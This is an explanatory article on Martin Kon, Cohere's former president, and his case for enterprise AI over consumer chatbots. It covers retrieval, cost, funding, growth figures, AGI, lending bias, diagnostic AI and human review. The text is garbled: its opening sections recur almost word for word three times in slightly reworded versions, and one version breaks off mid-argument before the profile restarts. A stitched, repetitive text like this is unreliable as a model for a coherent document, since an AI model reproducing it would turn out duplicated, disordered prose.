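# Martin Kon on enterprise AI, sovereignty and AI policy

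## Who is Martin Kon, and why did he back business AI over consumer chatbots and AGI?

Martin Kon is a Canadian technology executive who was president and chief operating officer of Cohere from early 2023 until August 2025. Cohere is a Toronto company that builds language models (software trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language) and sells them to companies and governments. Kon oversaw its revenue and fundraising, and spoke for it on panels, in the press and to policymakers. He publicly argued for enterprise AI, meaning AI that organisations buy for their own work, when most attention went to ChatGPT and other consumer chatbots.

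Kon holds a commerce degree from McGill University and an MBA from Queen's, according to MWC Barcelona's *Martin Kon*, a conference biography. He told Maclean's in 2023 that he began at the car-parts maker Bosch and spent 23 years in consulting. He was a partner at Oliver Wyman, where he ran the New York office, and a senior partner at Boston Consulting Group. He then became YouTube's finance chief, with the title of business finance officer, and also oversaw strategy, business operations and data analytics. In *A.I. startup Cohere lands a top YouTube exec*, Kahn (2022) reported in December 2022 that Kon was moving to Cohere, where he started in February 2023. Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, told Kahn that the company's main project was now getting its products to market, and that Kon had done this at YouTube.

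He gave up the presidency in August 2025, weeks after Cohere raised US$500 million at a valuation of US$6.8 billion. Hemmadi (2025), in *Cohere president Martin Kon steps aside in leadership shuffle*, reported two accounts of the departure. Cohere's head of communications said Kon had decided to step away after leading three large fundraising rounds in two years. Unnamed people familiar with the matter said the company had discussed his possible exit with investors. Both accounts can be true, and no public information settles how far the decision was his own. He kept his seat on the board, and his latest known title is President Emeritus and Strategic Advisor, according to 4YFN's *Martin Kon*, a speaker biography. Cohere has since chosen Ilhan Scheer, of the German AI company Aleph Alpha, as its new chief operating officer. According to Cohere's announcement, Scheer will take the post if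 the two companies' merger closes, which still needed regulatory approval in September 2026.

### What Cohere sells

Gomez founded Cohere in 2019 with Nick Frosst and Ivan Zhang. Its Command models write text. Its Embed and Rerank models handle retrieval, which means finding relevant passages in an organisation's documents so that a model can answer from them. North combines these models in a platform for building AI agents, which are programs that carry out office tasks in several steps. Customers can run the models on computers they control.

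Retrieval is important to Kon's argument. An embedding model turns each passage in an organization's documents into a list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When an employee asks a question, the system converts it in the same way and finds the passages whose numbers are closest. A reranking model then scores those passages against the question and puts the best first. The language model writes an answer from the top few passages. It doesn't need to have been trained on the documents, and its answer can cite them.

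### The public record

Kon has left few recorded remarks for someone who was a public face of a large AI company. He spoke to Fortune when Cohere hired him, to Maclean's for its March 2023 issue, and to The New Stack, a site for software developers, later that year. On 15 February 2024 he spoke on a panel at the Empire Club of Canada, a Toronto speakers' forum. The full transcript, Empire Club of Canada's *Charting Canada's AI Future* (2024), is the longest text of his own words. He gave an interview to the American business channel CNBC about two weeks after the panel and appeared on a Deloitte podcast in 2025.

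Kon also appeared at conferences, including MWC Barcelona, the start-up event 4YFN and a MaRS conference in Toronto, and in a New York Stock Exchange video of under five minutes about a hackathon. There seem to be biographies and listings for these appearances, but no transcripts. He does not appear to have testified before a parliamentary committee. Most of what follows therefore comes from the fifteen months between December 2022 and March 2024, when his job was to sell Cohere's models and raise money for the company.

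### The case for business AI

Kon's argument starts from a claim he made to Kahn, that 90% of enterprise data is unstructured, meaning it sits in emails, contracts and reports rather than in the rows and columns of a database. He sees language models as the key to that data. The 90% figure is loose, because unstructured data also includes images, audio and video, and Kahn's article gives no source for the number. Kon's argument needs only the weaker claim he made in Maclean's, that much of the data people generate is language.

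Kon said few companies could exploit this on their own, because building a large model takes very expensive supercomputing. Google had the machines but used much of its AI to improve its own products. Cohere could train on Google's chips through a partnership, and Kon described Cohere's business as bringing "Google-quality A.I. to the masses".

Kon thought companies would use the models mostly for search. At the Empire Club he acknowledged that people knew generative models from requests like a poem about a parakeet, but said enterprises were more excited about quickly searching large amounts of sensitive internal data scattered across separate systems. He told CNBC (2024) that search was the "real unlock" for enterprise and that Cohere's growth had come largely from search and retrieval.

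Kahn had set out a technical reason for this in 2022. Language models on their own made things up, could not easily cite a source and were hard to keep current. Retrieval eases all of these problems because the answer comes from documents that the company can update and an employee can check. The commercial weakness of this part of Kon's case is that it looks sound to imitators too, and any maker of language models can add retrieval.

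## Who is Martin Kon, and why did he back business AI over consumer chatbots and AGI?

Martin Kon is a Canadian technology executive who served as president and chief operating officer of Cohere from early 2023 until August 2025. Cohere is a Toronto company that builds language models (software trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language) and sells them to companies and governments. Kon oversaw its revenue and fundraising, and spoke for it on panels, in the press and in meetings with policymakers. He argued publicly for enterprise AI, meaning AI that organisations buy for their own work, while most attention went to ChatGPT and other chatbots for the general public.

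Kon holds a commerce degree from McGill University and an MBA from Queen's, according to *Martin Kon*, a conference biography from MWC Barcelona. He told Maclean's in 2023 that he began at the car-parts maker Bosch and spent 23 years in consulting. He was a partner at Oliver Wyman, where he ran the New York office, and a senior partner at Boston Consulting Group. At YouTube he was finance chief, with the title of business finance officer, and also oversaw strategy, business operations and data analytics. In December 2022, Kahn (2022) reported his move to Cohere in *A.I. startup Cohere lands a top YouTube exec*. Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, told Kahn that the company's main project was now getting its products to market, and that Kon had experience of this from YouTube. Kon started in February 2023.

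Kon gave up the presidency in August 2025, weeks after Cohere raised US$500 million at a valuation of US$6.8 billion. Hemmadi (2025), in *Cohere president Martin Kon steps aside in leadership shuffle*, reported two accounts of his departure. Cohere's head of communications said that Kon had decided to step away after leading three large fundraising rounds in two years, while unnamed people familiar with the matter said that the company had discussed his possible exit with investors. Both accounts can be true, and it isn't publicly known how far the decision was his own. He kept his seat on the board, and 4YFN's *Martin Kon*, a speaker biography, gives his latest known title as President Emeritus and Strategic Advisor. Cohere has since chosen Ilhan Scheer of the German AI company Aleph Alpha as its new chief operating officer. According to Cohere's announcement, Scheer will take the post if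 the merger of the two companies closes, which still needed regulatory approval in September 2026.

### What Cohere sells

Gomez founded Cohere in 2019 with Nick Frosst and Ivan Zhang. Cohere's Command models write text. Its Embed and Rerank models handle retrieval, which means finding relevant passages in an organisation's documents so that a model can answer from them. North combines these models in a platform for building AI agents, programs that carry out office tasks in several steps. Customers can run the models on computers they control.

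Kon's argument relies heavily on retrieval. In retrieval, an embedding model turns each passage in a set of documents into a list of numbers, with similar lists for passages that have similar meanings. When an employee asks a question, the system converts it the same way and finds the passages with the closest numbers. A reranking model then sorts those passages by how well they match the question, and the language model writes an answer from the top few. The language model doesn't need to have been trained on the documents, and its answer can cite them.

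### The public record

Kon has left a small public record for someone who was a public face of a large AI company. He spoke to Fortune when Cohere hired him, to Maclean's for its March 2023 issue, and to The New Stack, a site for software developers, in 2023. On 15 February 2024 he sat on a panel at the Empire Club of Canada, a Toronto speakers' forum. The transcript, Empire Club of Canada's *Charting Canada's AI Future* (2024), is the fullest text of his own words. An interview with the American business channel CNBC appeared about two weeks after the panel, and a Deloitte podcast followed in 2025.

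Kon also appeared at conferences, including MWC Barcelona, the start-up event 4YFN and a MaRS conference on AI, and in a New York Stock Exchange video of under five minutes about a hackathon. There seem to be biographies and listings for these appearances, but no transcripts. He does not appear to have testified before a parliamentary committee. His business argument therefore comes mostly from the fifteen months between December 2022 and March 2024, when his job was to sell Cohere's models and raise money for the company.

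### The case for business AI

Kon told Kahn that 90% of enterprise data is unstructured, meaning it sits in things like emails, contracts and reports rather than in the rows and columns of a database. He sees language models as the key to using this data. The 90% is a loose figure, because unstructured data also includes images, audio and video, and Kahn's article gives no source for the figure. But Kon's argument depends only on the weaker claim he made in Maclean's, that much of the data people generate is language.

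Kon said few companies could exploit this on their own, because building a large model takes very expensive supercomputing. Google had the machines but used much of its AI to improve its own products. Cohere had a partnership that let it train on Google's chips, and Kon described Cohere's business as bringing "Google-quality A.I. to the masses".

Kon thought companies would use the models largely for search. At the Empire Club, he said that most people knew generative models from requests like a poem about a parakeet, but that enterprises were more excited about quickly searching large amounts of sensitive internal data scattered across separate systems. He repeated the point to CNBC (2024), calling search the "real unlock" for enterprise and saying that Cohere's growth had come largely from search and retrieval.

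The demand Kon described had a technical basis, which Kahn had set out in 2022. Language models on their own made things up, could not easily cite a source and were hard to keep current. Retrieval eases all of these problems because the answer comes from documents that the company can update and an employee can check. The commercial problem is that any maker of language models can add retrieval.

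The best-known part of Kon's argument is about cost. He told CNBC that a company choosing vehicles for its field technicians would be impressed by a test drive in a Bugatti, an extremely expensive sports car, but would then notice the price and the lack of a trunk. The company needs a fleet of Ford F-150 pickup trucks instead. "We make F-150s," he said. In his Empire Club version, the Bugattis were for a sales force, and he explained that a system for tens of thousands of employees, or millions of customers, has to be efficient.

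Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 employees each ask a model 50 questions a day, 250 days a year. Those 125 million questions would cost $12.5 million a year at ten cents each, or $1.25 million at one cent. A slightly better model at ten times the price would have to earn back the extra $11.25 million on mostly routine questions. Gomez gave some support for this in June 2024, when he said that companies like Cohere were now spending more on computing power to run models for clients than to train them, as The Logic reported.

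The comparison makes Cohere's position look stronger than it is in one respect. Language model buyers can send routine questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one, whereas vehicle buyers have to commit to a fleet. The largest AI labs sell both kinds of model.

Kon also thought that a start-up should not try to serve both consumers and enterprises. He told CNBC that he had rarely seen a company succeed with both at once, "let alone a startup", and that Cohere did not have to raise billions of dollars to run a free consumer service. The evidence on this is mixed. His two best-known rivals were already serving both markets: OpenAI had launched a business version of ChatGPT in August 2023, and Anthropic had opened its formerly business-only Claude to the public a month earlier. Cohere still measures itself against both companies, and it has since raised billions without a consumer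 service.

Cohere's own focus has also shifted a little. Kon told the Empire Club that Cohere did not make apps, only the models and tools others could use to build them. An announcement from the pension investor PSP Investments shows that by August 2025 the company was promoting its own suite of enterprise applications, with North as the flagship. Its customers are still organisations, however. AFP's *Canada buying stake in AI firm Cohere to bolster tech sovereignty* (2026) describes a company that builds for businesses and governments and pays less attention to consumer applications.

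Some AI companies had taken money from Nvidia or Microsoft on terms that tied them to the investor's chips or software. Kon told CNBC that Cohere had never accepted a conditional investment, from Nvidia or anyone else, and had chosen this so it could say "we're not beholden to anyone". This independence is useful commercially because a company whose software can run on any chip and any cloud can work wherever the customer's data already is.

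That claim no longer describes Cohere's funding. In October 2026 the federal government agreed to buy a stake of up to C$1.6 billion, which the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026) describes as a commercial investment. Cohere made commitments in return. Dina (2026), in *‘Frontier fatalism’*, reported that the company plans to keep its headquarters in Canada and to invest about US$1.2 billion in computing infrastructure there by 2030. These strings differ from the ones Kon was talking about because they tie Cohere to Canada but leave it free to choose its chips. Kon had left management by then, but he still sits on the board of the company whose policy he was describing.

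### Consumer products and AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. Several of Cohere's leaders have said that the company should not pursue it, but the record does not support counting Kon among them. He never mentions AGI in the Empire Club transcript or the CNBC interview. When the Empire Club moderator brought up existential risk among other dangers, Kon talked about regulation, bias and misinformation. He did argue against building for consumers.

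The statements rejecting AGI came from Kon's colleagues, and most came later. Frosst told CNBC (2025) that the companies he met asked about automating payroll, research and fraud detection. In early 2026 he said that Cohere was not chasing AGI or a "digital god", according to BetaKit's *Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst wants to build more Canadian, less Silicon Valley-centric*. Balakrishnan's *Cohere’s Nick Frosst says it’s time to stop chasing artificial general intelligence* reported that he has also called on the industry to stop chasing it. Joelle Pineau, the chief AI officer, presented "ROI over AGI" (ROI is return on investment) as the company's rallying cry in a May 2026 interview with AFP, *Canada's Cohere embraces 'low drama' amid AI giant tumult*. She had joined in August 2025, the month Kon stepped down.

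Frosst argues that language models are very useful but will not turn into a god inside a computer. Kon's claim is about customers and costs, and it could be true whether or not AGI arrives. He still told the Empire Club that AI was the biggest disruption since the Mosaic browser brought the web to the general public in 1993, and that companies slow to adopt it could fail as Blockbuster did.

His silence on AGI leaves a gap in his argument. If general models improve until one of them can do most office work well and cheaply, the distinction between sports cars and trucks would no longer matter much, and a company that sells AI built for business would have a problem whatever it thinks of superintelligence.

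### How the bet has gone

Kon told CNBC that 2023 had been the year of the proof of concept and that 2024 was becoming the year of deployment at scale. Cohere was then much smaller than it is now. Bloomberg (2024) put its annualised revenue at US$22 million in March 2024, and Kon told the publication that revenue had risen 60% in the first ten weeks of that year.

| Date | Revenue | Valuation | Source |
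|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | – | US$2.2 billion | CNBC |
| March 2024 | US$22 million, annualised | – | Bloomberg |
| August 2025 | – | US$6.8 billion | Hemmadi |
| Early 2026 | US$240 million, annual recurring | – | BetaKit |
| October 2026 | Annual recurring revenue up more than 165% in the year to September | US$20.5 billion before new money | Dina |

Cohere gives its latest valuation as C$35.7 billion, which matches the table's US$20.5 billion plus up to US$5 billion of new money. Kon's 4YFN biography, written after the August 2025 round, lists revenue of over US$150 million. Growth of 165% on a base of that size would bring revenue to around US$400 million, though this is a rough inference.

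Cohere reports 300 customers, twenty times as many as a year before, which implies that it had about 15 in the autumn of 2025. If the customer and revenue growth figures are on the same basis, revenue per customer has fallen to roughly an eighth of what it was. That would fit a company that began with a few very large contracts and is now selling more widely. Its customers include Fujitsu and PwC, as well as three Canadian companies, Bell Canada, RBC and TD Bank. The Canadian customers are a change from 2024, when Kon said that almost all revenue came from abroad.

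So an AI company can build a business selling to enterprises without a consumer product. It is harder to say whether Cohere's growth confirms Kon's reasons, because the company now sells something a little different. In 2024 he pitched efficiency and search. The headline of the October 2026 funding announcement from Cohere (2026) cites demand for "secure, sovereign AI", and Pineau told AFP that some customers in Europe and Asia were afraid of being locked out of American technology. A ministry that buys Cohere's model for that reason might have done so even if it were more expensive than its rivals. The wider promise of deployment at scale has also been met unevenly. BetaKit cites a much-discussed MIT study in which 95% of corporate generative AI pilots failed. Frosst replied that Cohere's internal numbers were closer to the reverse, but outsiders cannot check them.

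The strongest argument against the bet is that the largest laboratories' general models now write software, work through long documents and carry out office tasks that once required a specialised product, and these models keep getting cheaper. If both models in the invented example above became a hundred times cheaper, the more expensive one would cost $125,000 a year and the other $12,500. A firm with 10,000 employees would be unlikely to choose between them on price.

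Cohere has an answer on cost, and I would call it a partial one.

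## Who is Martin Kon, and why did he back business AI over consumer chatbots and AGI?

Martin Kon is a Canadian technology executive who was president and chief operating officer of Cohere from early 2023 until August 2025. Cohere is a Toronto company that builds language models (software trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language) and sells them to companies and governments. Kon oversaw its revenue and fundraising, and spoke for it on panels, in the press and in meetings with policymakers. He argued publicly for enterprise AI, meaning AI that organisations buy for their own work, while most attention went to ChatGPT and other chatbots for the general public.

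Kon holds a commerce degree from McGill University and an MBA from Queen's, according to *Martin Kon*, a conference biography from MWC Barcelona. He told Maclean's in 2023 that he began his career at the car-parts maker Bosch and spent 23 years in consulting. He was a partner at Oliver Wyman, where he ran the New York office, and a senior partner at Boston Consulting Group. At YouTube he was finance chief, with the title of business finance officer, and also oversaw strategy, business operations and data analytics. In *A.I. startup Cohere lands a top YouTube exec*, Kahn (2022) reported in December 2022 that Kon was moving to Cohere. Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, told Kahn that the company's main project was now getting its products to market, and that Kon had experience of this from YouTube. Kon started in February 2023.

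Kon gave up the presidency in August 2025, weeks after Cohere raised US$500 million at a valuation of US$6.8 billion. Cohere's head of communications said that he had decided to step away after leading three large fundraising rounds in two years, according to Hemmadi (2025) in *Cohere president Martin Kon steps aside in leadership shuffle*. The same article cited unnamed people with knowledge of the matter, who said that the company had discussed his possible exit with investors. Both accounts can be true, and no public source establishes how far the decision was his own. He kept his seat on the board, and his latest known title is President Emeritus and Strategic Advisor, according to 4YFN's speaker biography, *Martin Kon*. Cohere has since chosen Ilhan Scheer of the German AI company Aleph Alpha as its new chief operating officer. According to Cohere's announcement, Scheer will take the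 post if the two companies complete their merger, which still needed regulatory approval in September 2026.

### What Cohere sells

Gomez founded Cohere in 2019 with Nick Frosst and Ivan Zhang. Its Command models write text. Its Embed and Rerank models handle retrieval, finding relevant passages in an organisation's documents so that a model can answer from them. North combines these models in a platform for building AI agents, which are programs that carry out office tasks in several steps. Customers can run the models on computers they control.

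Kon's argument relies heavily on retrieval. In retrieval, an embedding model turns each document passage into a list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When an employee asks a question, the system converts it the same way and picks the passages whose numbers are closest. A reranking model scores those passages against the question and puts the best first. The language model then writes an answer from the top few. It doesn't need to have been trained on the documents, and its answer can cite them.

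### The public record

Kon has said little on the record for someone who was a public face of a large AI company. He spoke to Fortune when Cohere hired him. In 2023 he spoke to Maclean's for its March issue and to The New Stack, a site for software developers. On 15 February 2024 he sat on a panel at the Empire Club of Canada, a Toronto speakers' forum. Empire Club of Canada's *Charting Canada's AI Future* (2024), the transcript of that panel, is the fullest text of his own words. His interview with the American business channel CNBC appeared about two weeks later, and a Deloitte podcast with him followed in 2025.

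He also spoke at conferences, including MWC Barcelona, the start-up event 4YFN and a MaRS conference on AI, and appeared in a New York Stock Exchange video of under five minutes about a hackathon. There seem to be biographies and listings for these appearances but no transcripts. Kon does not appear to have testified before a parliamentary committee. His business argument therefore comes mostly from statements he made in the fifteen months between December 2022 and March 2024, when his job was to sell Cohere's models and raise money for the company.

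### The case for business AI

Kon's argument starts from the kind of data companies hold. He told Kahn that 90% of enterprise data is unstructured, meaning that it sits in emails, contracts, reports and the like rather than in the rows and columns of a database, and that language models are the key to it. The 90% figure is loose, because unstructured data also includes images, audio and video, and Kahn's article gives no source for the figure. In Maclean's, Kon made the weaker claim that much of the data people generate is language, which is enough for his argument.

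Kon said few companies could exploit this on their own, because building a large model takes very expensive supercomputing. Google had the supercomputers but used much of its AI to improve its own products. A partnership let Cohere train on Google's chips, and Kon described Cohere's business as bringing "Google-quality A.I. to the masses".

Kon thought companies would use the models largely for search. He told the Empire Club that most people knew generative models from requests like a poem about a parakeet, but that enterprises were more excited about quickly searching large amounts of sensitive internal data scattered across separate systems. He told CNBC (2024) that search was the "real unlock" for enterprise and that Cohere's growth had come largely from search and retrieval.

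Kahn had given a technical reason for this in 2022: language models on their own made things up, could not easily cite a source and were hard to keep current. Retrieval eases these problems because answers come from documents that a company can update and its employees can check. So the demand Kon described had a real basis. The commercial problem is that any maker of language models can add retrieval.

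Part of Kon's argument was about cost. He told CNBC that a company choosing vehicles for its field technicians would be impressed by a test drive in a Bugatti, an expensive sports car, but would then run into the price and the lack of a trunk. The company would need a fleet of Ford F-150 pickup trucks instead. "We make F-150s," he said. He made the same comparison at the Empire Club, using a sales force as the example, and said that a system for tens of thousands of employees or millions of customers has to be efficient.

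Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 10,000 employees each ask a model 50 questions a day, 250 days a year. Those 125 million questions would cost $12.5 million a year at ten cents each, or $1.25 million at one cent. A model that is slightly better but ten times as expensive would have to justify the extra $11.25 million on mostly routine questions. Gomez gave some support for this reasoning in June 2024, when he said that companies like Cohere were now spending more on computing power to run models for clients than to train them, as The Logic reported.

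The comparison overstates Cohere's advantage in one respect. Companies don't have to commit to one language model the way they commit to a fleet of vehicles. They can send routine questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model, and the largest laboratories sell both.

Kon also thought that a start-up should not try to serve two markets. He told CNBC that he had rarely seen a company succeed with consumers and enterprises at the same time, "let alone a startup". Anthropic and OpenAI are evidence against this. Anthropic had opened its formerly business-only Claude to the public in July 2023, and OpenAI had launched a business version of ChatGPT a month later. Both have since grown far larger than Cohere while selling to both markets. Kon also told CNBC that Cohere did not have to raise billions of dollars to run a free consumer service, but it has since raised billions without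 offering one.

Cohere's own focus has also shifted a little. Kon told the Empire Club that Cohere did not make apps, only the models and tools that others could use to build them. An announcement from the pension investor PSP Investments shows that by August 2025 the company was promoting its own suite of enterprise applications, with North as the flagship. Its customers are still organisations. AFP's *Canada buying stake in AI firm Cohere to bolster tech sovereignty* (2026) describes a company that builds for businesses and governments and pays less attention to consumer applications.

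Some AI companies had taken money from Nvidia or Microsoft on terms that tied them to the investor's chips or software. Kon insisted to CNBC that Cohere had never accepted a conditional investment, from Nvidia or anyone else, and had chosen not to so that it could say "we're not beholden to anyone". This independence is useful for business because a company that can run on any chip and any cloud can operate wherever the customer's data already is.

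That claim no longer describes Cohere's funding. In October 2026 the federal government committed to buying a stake of up to C$1.6 billion, which the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026) describes as a commercial investment. Cohere made commitments in return, and Dina (2026) reported in *‘Frontier fatalism’* that the company plans to keep its headquarters in Canada and to invest about US$1.2 billion in computing infrastructure there by 2030. These strings differ from the ones Kon was talking about because they tie Cohere to Canada and don't oblige it to buy a particular investor's chips.

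### Consumer products and AGI

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. Several of Cohere's leaders have said that the company is not pursuing it. Kon argued against building for consumers, but his record does not show him ruling out AGI. He never mentions it in the Empire Club transcript or the CNBC interview. When the Empire Club moderator brought up existential risk among other dangers, Kon talked about regulation, bias and misinformation.

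The rejections of AGI came from Kon's colleagues. Frosst told CNBC (2025) that the companies he met asked about automating payroll, research and fraud detection, and that he was content to stay out of the AGI conversation. In early 2026 he said that Cohere was not chasing AGI or a "digital god", according to BetaKit's *Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst wants to build more Canadian, less Silicon Valley-centric*. Balakrishnan's *Cohere’s Nick Frosst says it’s time to stop chasing artificial general intelligence* reported that he has also told others to give it up. The slogan "ROI over AGI", where ROI stands for return on investment, comes from Joelle Pineau, the chief AI officer, who presented it as a phrase the company rallies around in AFP's May 2026 interview, *Canada's Cohere embraces 'low drama' amid AI giant tumult*. She joined in 2025, at about the time Kon stepped down.

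Frosst makes a claim about the technology, that language models are very useful but are not a god inside a computer. Kon's claim is about customers and costs, and it could be true whether or not AGI arrives. He still described AI to the Empire Club as the biggest disruption since the Mosaic browser helped to make the internet mainstream in 1993, and said that companies slow to adopt it could fail as the video-rental chain Blockbuster did.

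His silence on AGI leaves a gap in his argument. If general models improve until one of them can do most office work well and cheaply, the distinction between the sports car and the truck stops mattering much, and a company that sells AI built for business has a problem whatever it thinks of superintelligence.

### How the bet has gone

Kon told CNBC that 2023 had been the year of the proof of concept and that 2024 was becoming the year of deployment at scale. Cohere was much smaller then than it is now. Bloomberg (2024) reported that its annualised revenue was US$22 million in March 2024, and quoted Kon's figure of 60% growth in the first ten weeks of that year.

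| Date | Revenue | Valuation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | – | US$2.2 billion | CNBC |
| March 2024 | US$22 million, annualised | – | Bloomberg |
| August 2025 | – | US$6.8 billion | Hemmadi |
| Early 2026 | US$240 million, annual recurring | – | BetaKit |
| October 2026 | Annual recurring revenue up more than 165% in the year to September | US$20.5 billion before new money | Dina |

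Cohere puts its latest valuation at C$35.7 billion, which matches the US$20.5 billion figure plus up to US$5 billion of new money. Kon's 4YFN biography, written after the August 2025 round, lists revenue of over US$150 million. Growth of 165% from that base would bring revenue to around US$400 million, though this is a rough inference.

Cohere reports 300 customers, twenty times as many as a year before, which implies that it had about 15 in the autumn of 2025. If the revenue and customer growth figures are on the same basis, revenue per customer has fallen to roughly an eighth. That would fit a company that began with a few very large contracts and now sells more widely. Its customers include Fujitsu and PwC, as well as three Canadian companies, Bell Canada, RBC and TD Bank. The Canadian customers are a change from 2024, when Kon said that almost all revenue came from abroad.

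So there is a business in enterprise AI without a consumer product. It is harder to say whether the growth confirms Kon's reasons, because Cohere now sells something a little different. In 2024 he pitched efficiency and search. In the headline of its October 2026 funding announcement, Cohere (2026) cited demand for "secure, sovereign AI", and Pineau told AFP that some customers in Europe and Asia feared losing access to American technology. A ministry that buys Cohere for that reason might do so even if the model cost more than its rivals. Deployment at scale has also been uneven. BetaKit cites an MIT study which found that 95% of corporate generative AI pilots fail. Frosst replied that Cohere's internal numbers were closer to the inverse, but outsiders cannot check them.

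The strongest evidence against the bet on business AI is the progress of general models. The largest laboratories' models now write software, work through long documents and carry out office tasks that once needed a specialised product, and their prices keep dropping. If both models in the invented example above became a hundred times cheaper, the more expensive one would cost $125,000 a year and the other $12,500. A firm with 10,000 employees would be unlikely to choose between them on price.

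Some of this helps Cohere, because the price of a given quality of answer falls partly as small models improve, and Cohere has bet on small models. The newest and largest models stay expensive, and an agent may call a model hundreds of times to finish one task, so running costs become a concern again once a company moves from asking questions to using agents. In May 2026 Cohere released Command A+, which is twice as fast as its earlier models, according to BetaKit's *Cohere releases its most powerful AI model as open source*. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides the work among sub-models so that only part of the model runs for any given piece of text. But being faster than Cohere's older models doesn't show whether Command A+ is cheaper to run than a small model from OpenAI or Google.

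Control is the stronger part of the reply, since a lower price does not help a bank that isn't allowed to send its files to another company's servers. Anyone can download the weights of Command A+, the numbers that make up the trained model, and run it in-house. On control, it competes with other free models, and BetaKit notes that open-source AI is becoming concentrated in China. A customer that rules out both Chinese and American suppliers has few options. Fortune (2026) counts Cohere and the Paris company Mistral among the only prominent developers of large models outside those two countries.

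## Which AI risks does Kon take seriously, and what does private deployment protect against?

The risks Kon discusses are close to problems that banks and hospitals already know. When Maclean's asked him in 2023 whether the speed of innovation at Cohere ever scared him, he said it "doesn't scare me" as long as people with good values were in charge, and he said Cohere's founders had such values. This is a weak safeguard because outsiders can't easily check anyone's values, and people change jobs, as Kon did in 2025.

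A year later he told the Empire Club of Canada that it was extremely important to think about risks such as bias and misinformation, but he wasn't very worried about misinformation. He said YouTube had dealt with it for years and would have to get a bit better at that now that misinformation was more sophisticated. *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction ‘absurd use’* (Mollman, 2023) reports Gomez's more specific worry that bot farms could now flood social media with accounts that pass for people. Readers who keep seeing the same idea start to think everyone agrees with it. Removing false videos doesn't solve that problem, and Gomez wanted platforms to verify that their users are human.

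Kon also said that "the horse is out of the barn" and that AI could not be stopped or slowed. This is true of models that people have already downloaded. It is much less clear for the next generation of models, because Kon had said that few companies could afford the supercomputing to build a large one. Jordan Jacobs, the investor who moderated the panel, had just told the audience that a single manufacturer in Taiwan made over 90% of leading AI chips. Governments may not want to slow the industry, but they could put pressure on that manufacturer or on the few companies able to build large models.

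Kon's main safeguard was a human in the loop, a person who reviews an AI system's output before a decision takes effect. He said a chatbot should not prescribe drugs, but it could give a pharmacist far more information and leave the pharmacist to check the result. A loan officer could use AI the same way.

### Is AI fairer than a loan officer and better than a doctor?

Kon defended AI against the charge of bias by saying that it made loan decisions with "substantially lower" bias than humans, and that tools from Google and others made better diagnoses than doctors. He cited no studies for either claim.

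Good evidence supports the lending claim in some settings. *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2021) studied a high-cost British lender that assigned applications to its loan examiners almost at random. If examiners treat everyone alike, the borrowers who only just get approved should be about equally profitable in every group. Immigrants and older people who only just got approved were more profitable over the long run, so the examiners were holding them to a higher standard. A machine-learning rule that predicted long-run profit would have removed this bias and made the lender more money.

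The results from the American mortgage market are mixed. *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) compared the interest rates of borrowers who posed the same credit risk to the lender. Black and Latino borrowers paid higher rates, which cost them over $450 million a year in total. Online lenders that relied on algorithms had a smaller gap on some government-insured loans, but about the same gap as other lenders on loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

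Neither study tested a language model, which is what Cohere sells. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (2024), Bowen, Price and colleagues changed the applicant's race and credit score on real mortgage applications and asked leading language models for a recommendation. With one model, Black applicants needed credit scores about 120 points higher than white applicants to get the same approval rate. Adding an instruction to make unbiased decisions closed the gap in approvals.

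So Kon's claim is too broad. It applies more to a model that predicts repayment than to a general language model reading an application. But Mara Lederman, a health-AI executive on the panel, replied with the better point that people can audit a machine's decisions. A bank can run the same application through a model twice and change only the applicant's race, which it can't do with a loan officer.

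The diagnosis claim has held up better. A month before the panel, Google researchers released *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI*, in which actors played patients in 149 scenarios and consulted either an AI system or one of 20 primary care doctors by text chat. The AI system's diagnoses were more accurate. Microsoft AI (2026) reported a larger advantage in *Building Medical Superintelligence*, its account of a study published in *Science* that October. Microsoft's system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. The system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases, against 36% for physicians with reference materials, and 80% of more typical emergency cases, against 47%. Findings in a simulated case are available on request, so these comparisons don't test the ability to examine a patient and notice something odd.

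### Does human review catch the errors?

Kon's two positions are in tension, because if the machine diagnoses better than the doctor, it isn't obvious what the doctor's review adds. Out of 100 of Microsoft's hard cases, the system gets 83 right and 17 wrong. A reviewing doctor improves on this only by correcting more errors than he or she introduces, which may be difficult for someone who would have solved 36 of the cases alone.

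Reviewers also tend to defer to AI. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, along with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

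The time savings used to sell the product make this worse, because a careful reviewer would need much of that time. Kon told the panel that doctors spend three and a half hours a day typing up notes and discharging patients, and that Larry Ellison of Oracle believed Cohere's technology could cut this to 20 minutes. A doctor with 20 patients would then have one minute to complete each patient's paperwork and correct any errors in it.

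Human review can still work if an organisation designs it well. A loan officer can record a judgement before seeing the model's, and the bank can insert known errors to measure how many its staff catch. Review also leaves someone accountable for the decision. But a rule that only requires a human in the loop doesn't ensure any of this, and Kon did not say how he would test whether the human was paying attention.

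### Following one query through two systems

Private deployment addresses a different risk, losing control of data. The customer runs the model on computers it controls, so its data does not pass to the model's maker. Gomez told Axios in 2023 that businesses needed protection against models picking up proprietary data and leaking it to the outside world.

Suppose a loan officer asks an AI assistant whether a bakery has broken the terms of an earlier loan. The bank's software finds the loan contract and the bakery's latest accounts, and combines the relevant passages with the question. If the bank uses a vendor-hosted service, the software encrypts all this and sends it to the vendor. The vendor's servers decrypt it, because an ordinary language model can't process encrypted text. The model writes an answer, and the vendor sends it back. The vendor may keep a copy for a time to check for abuse.

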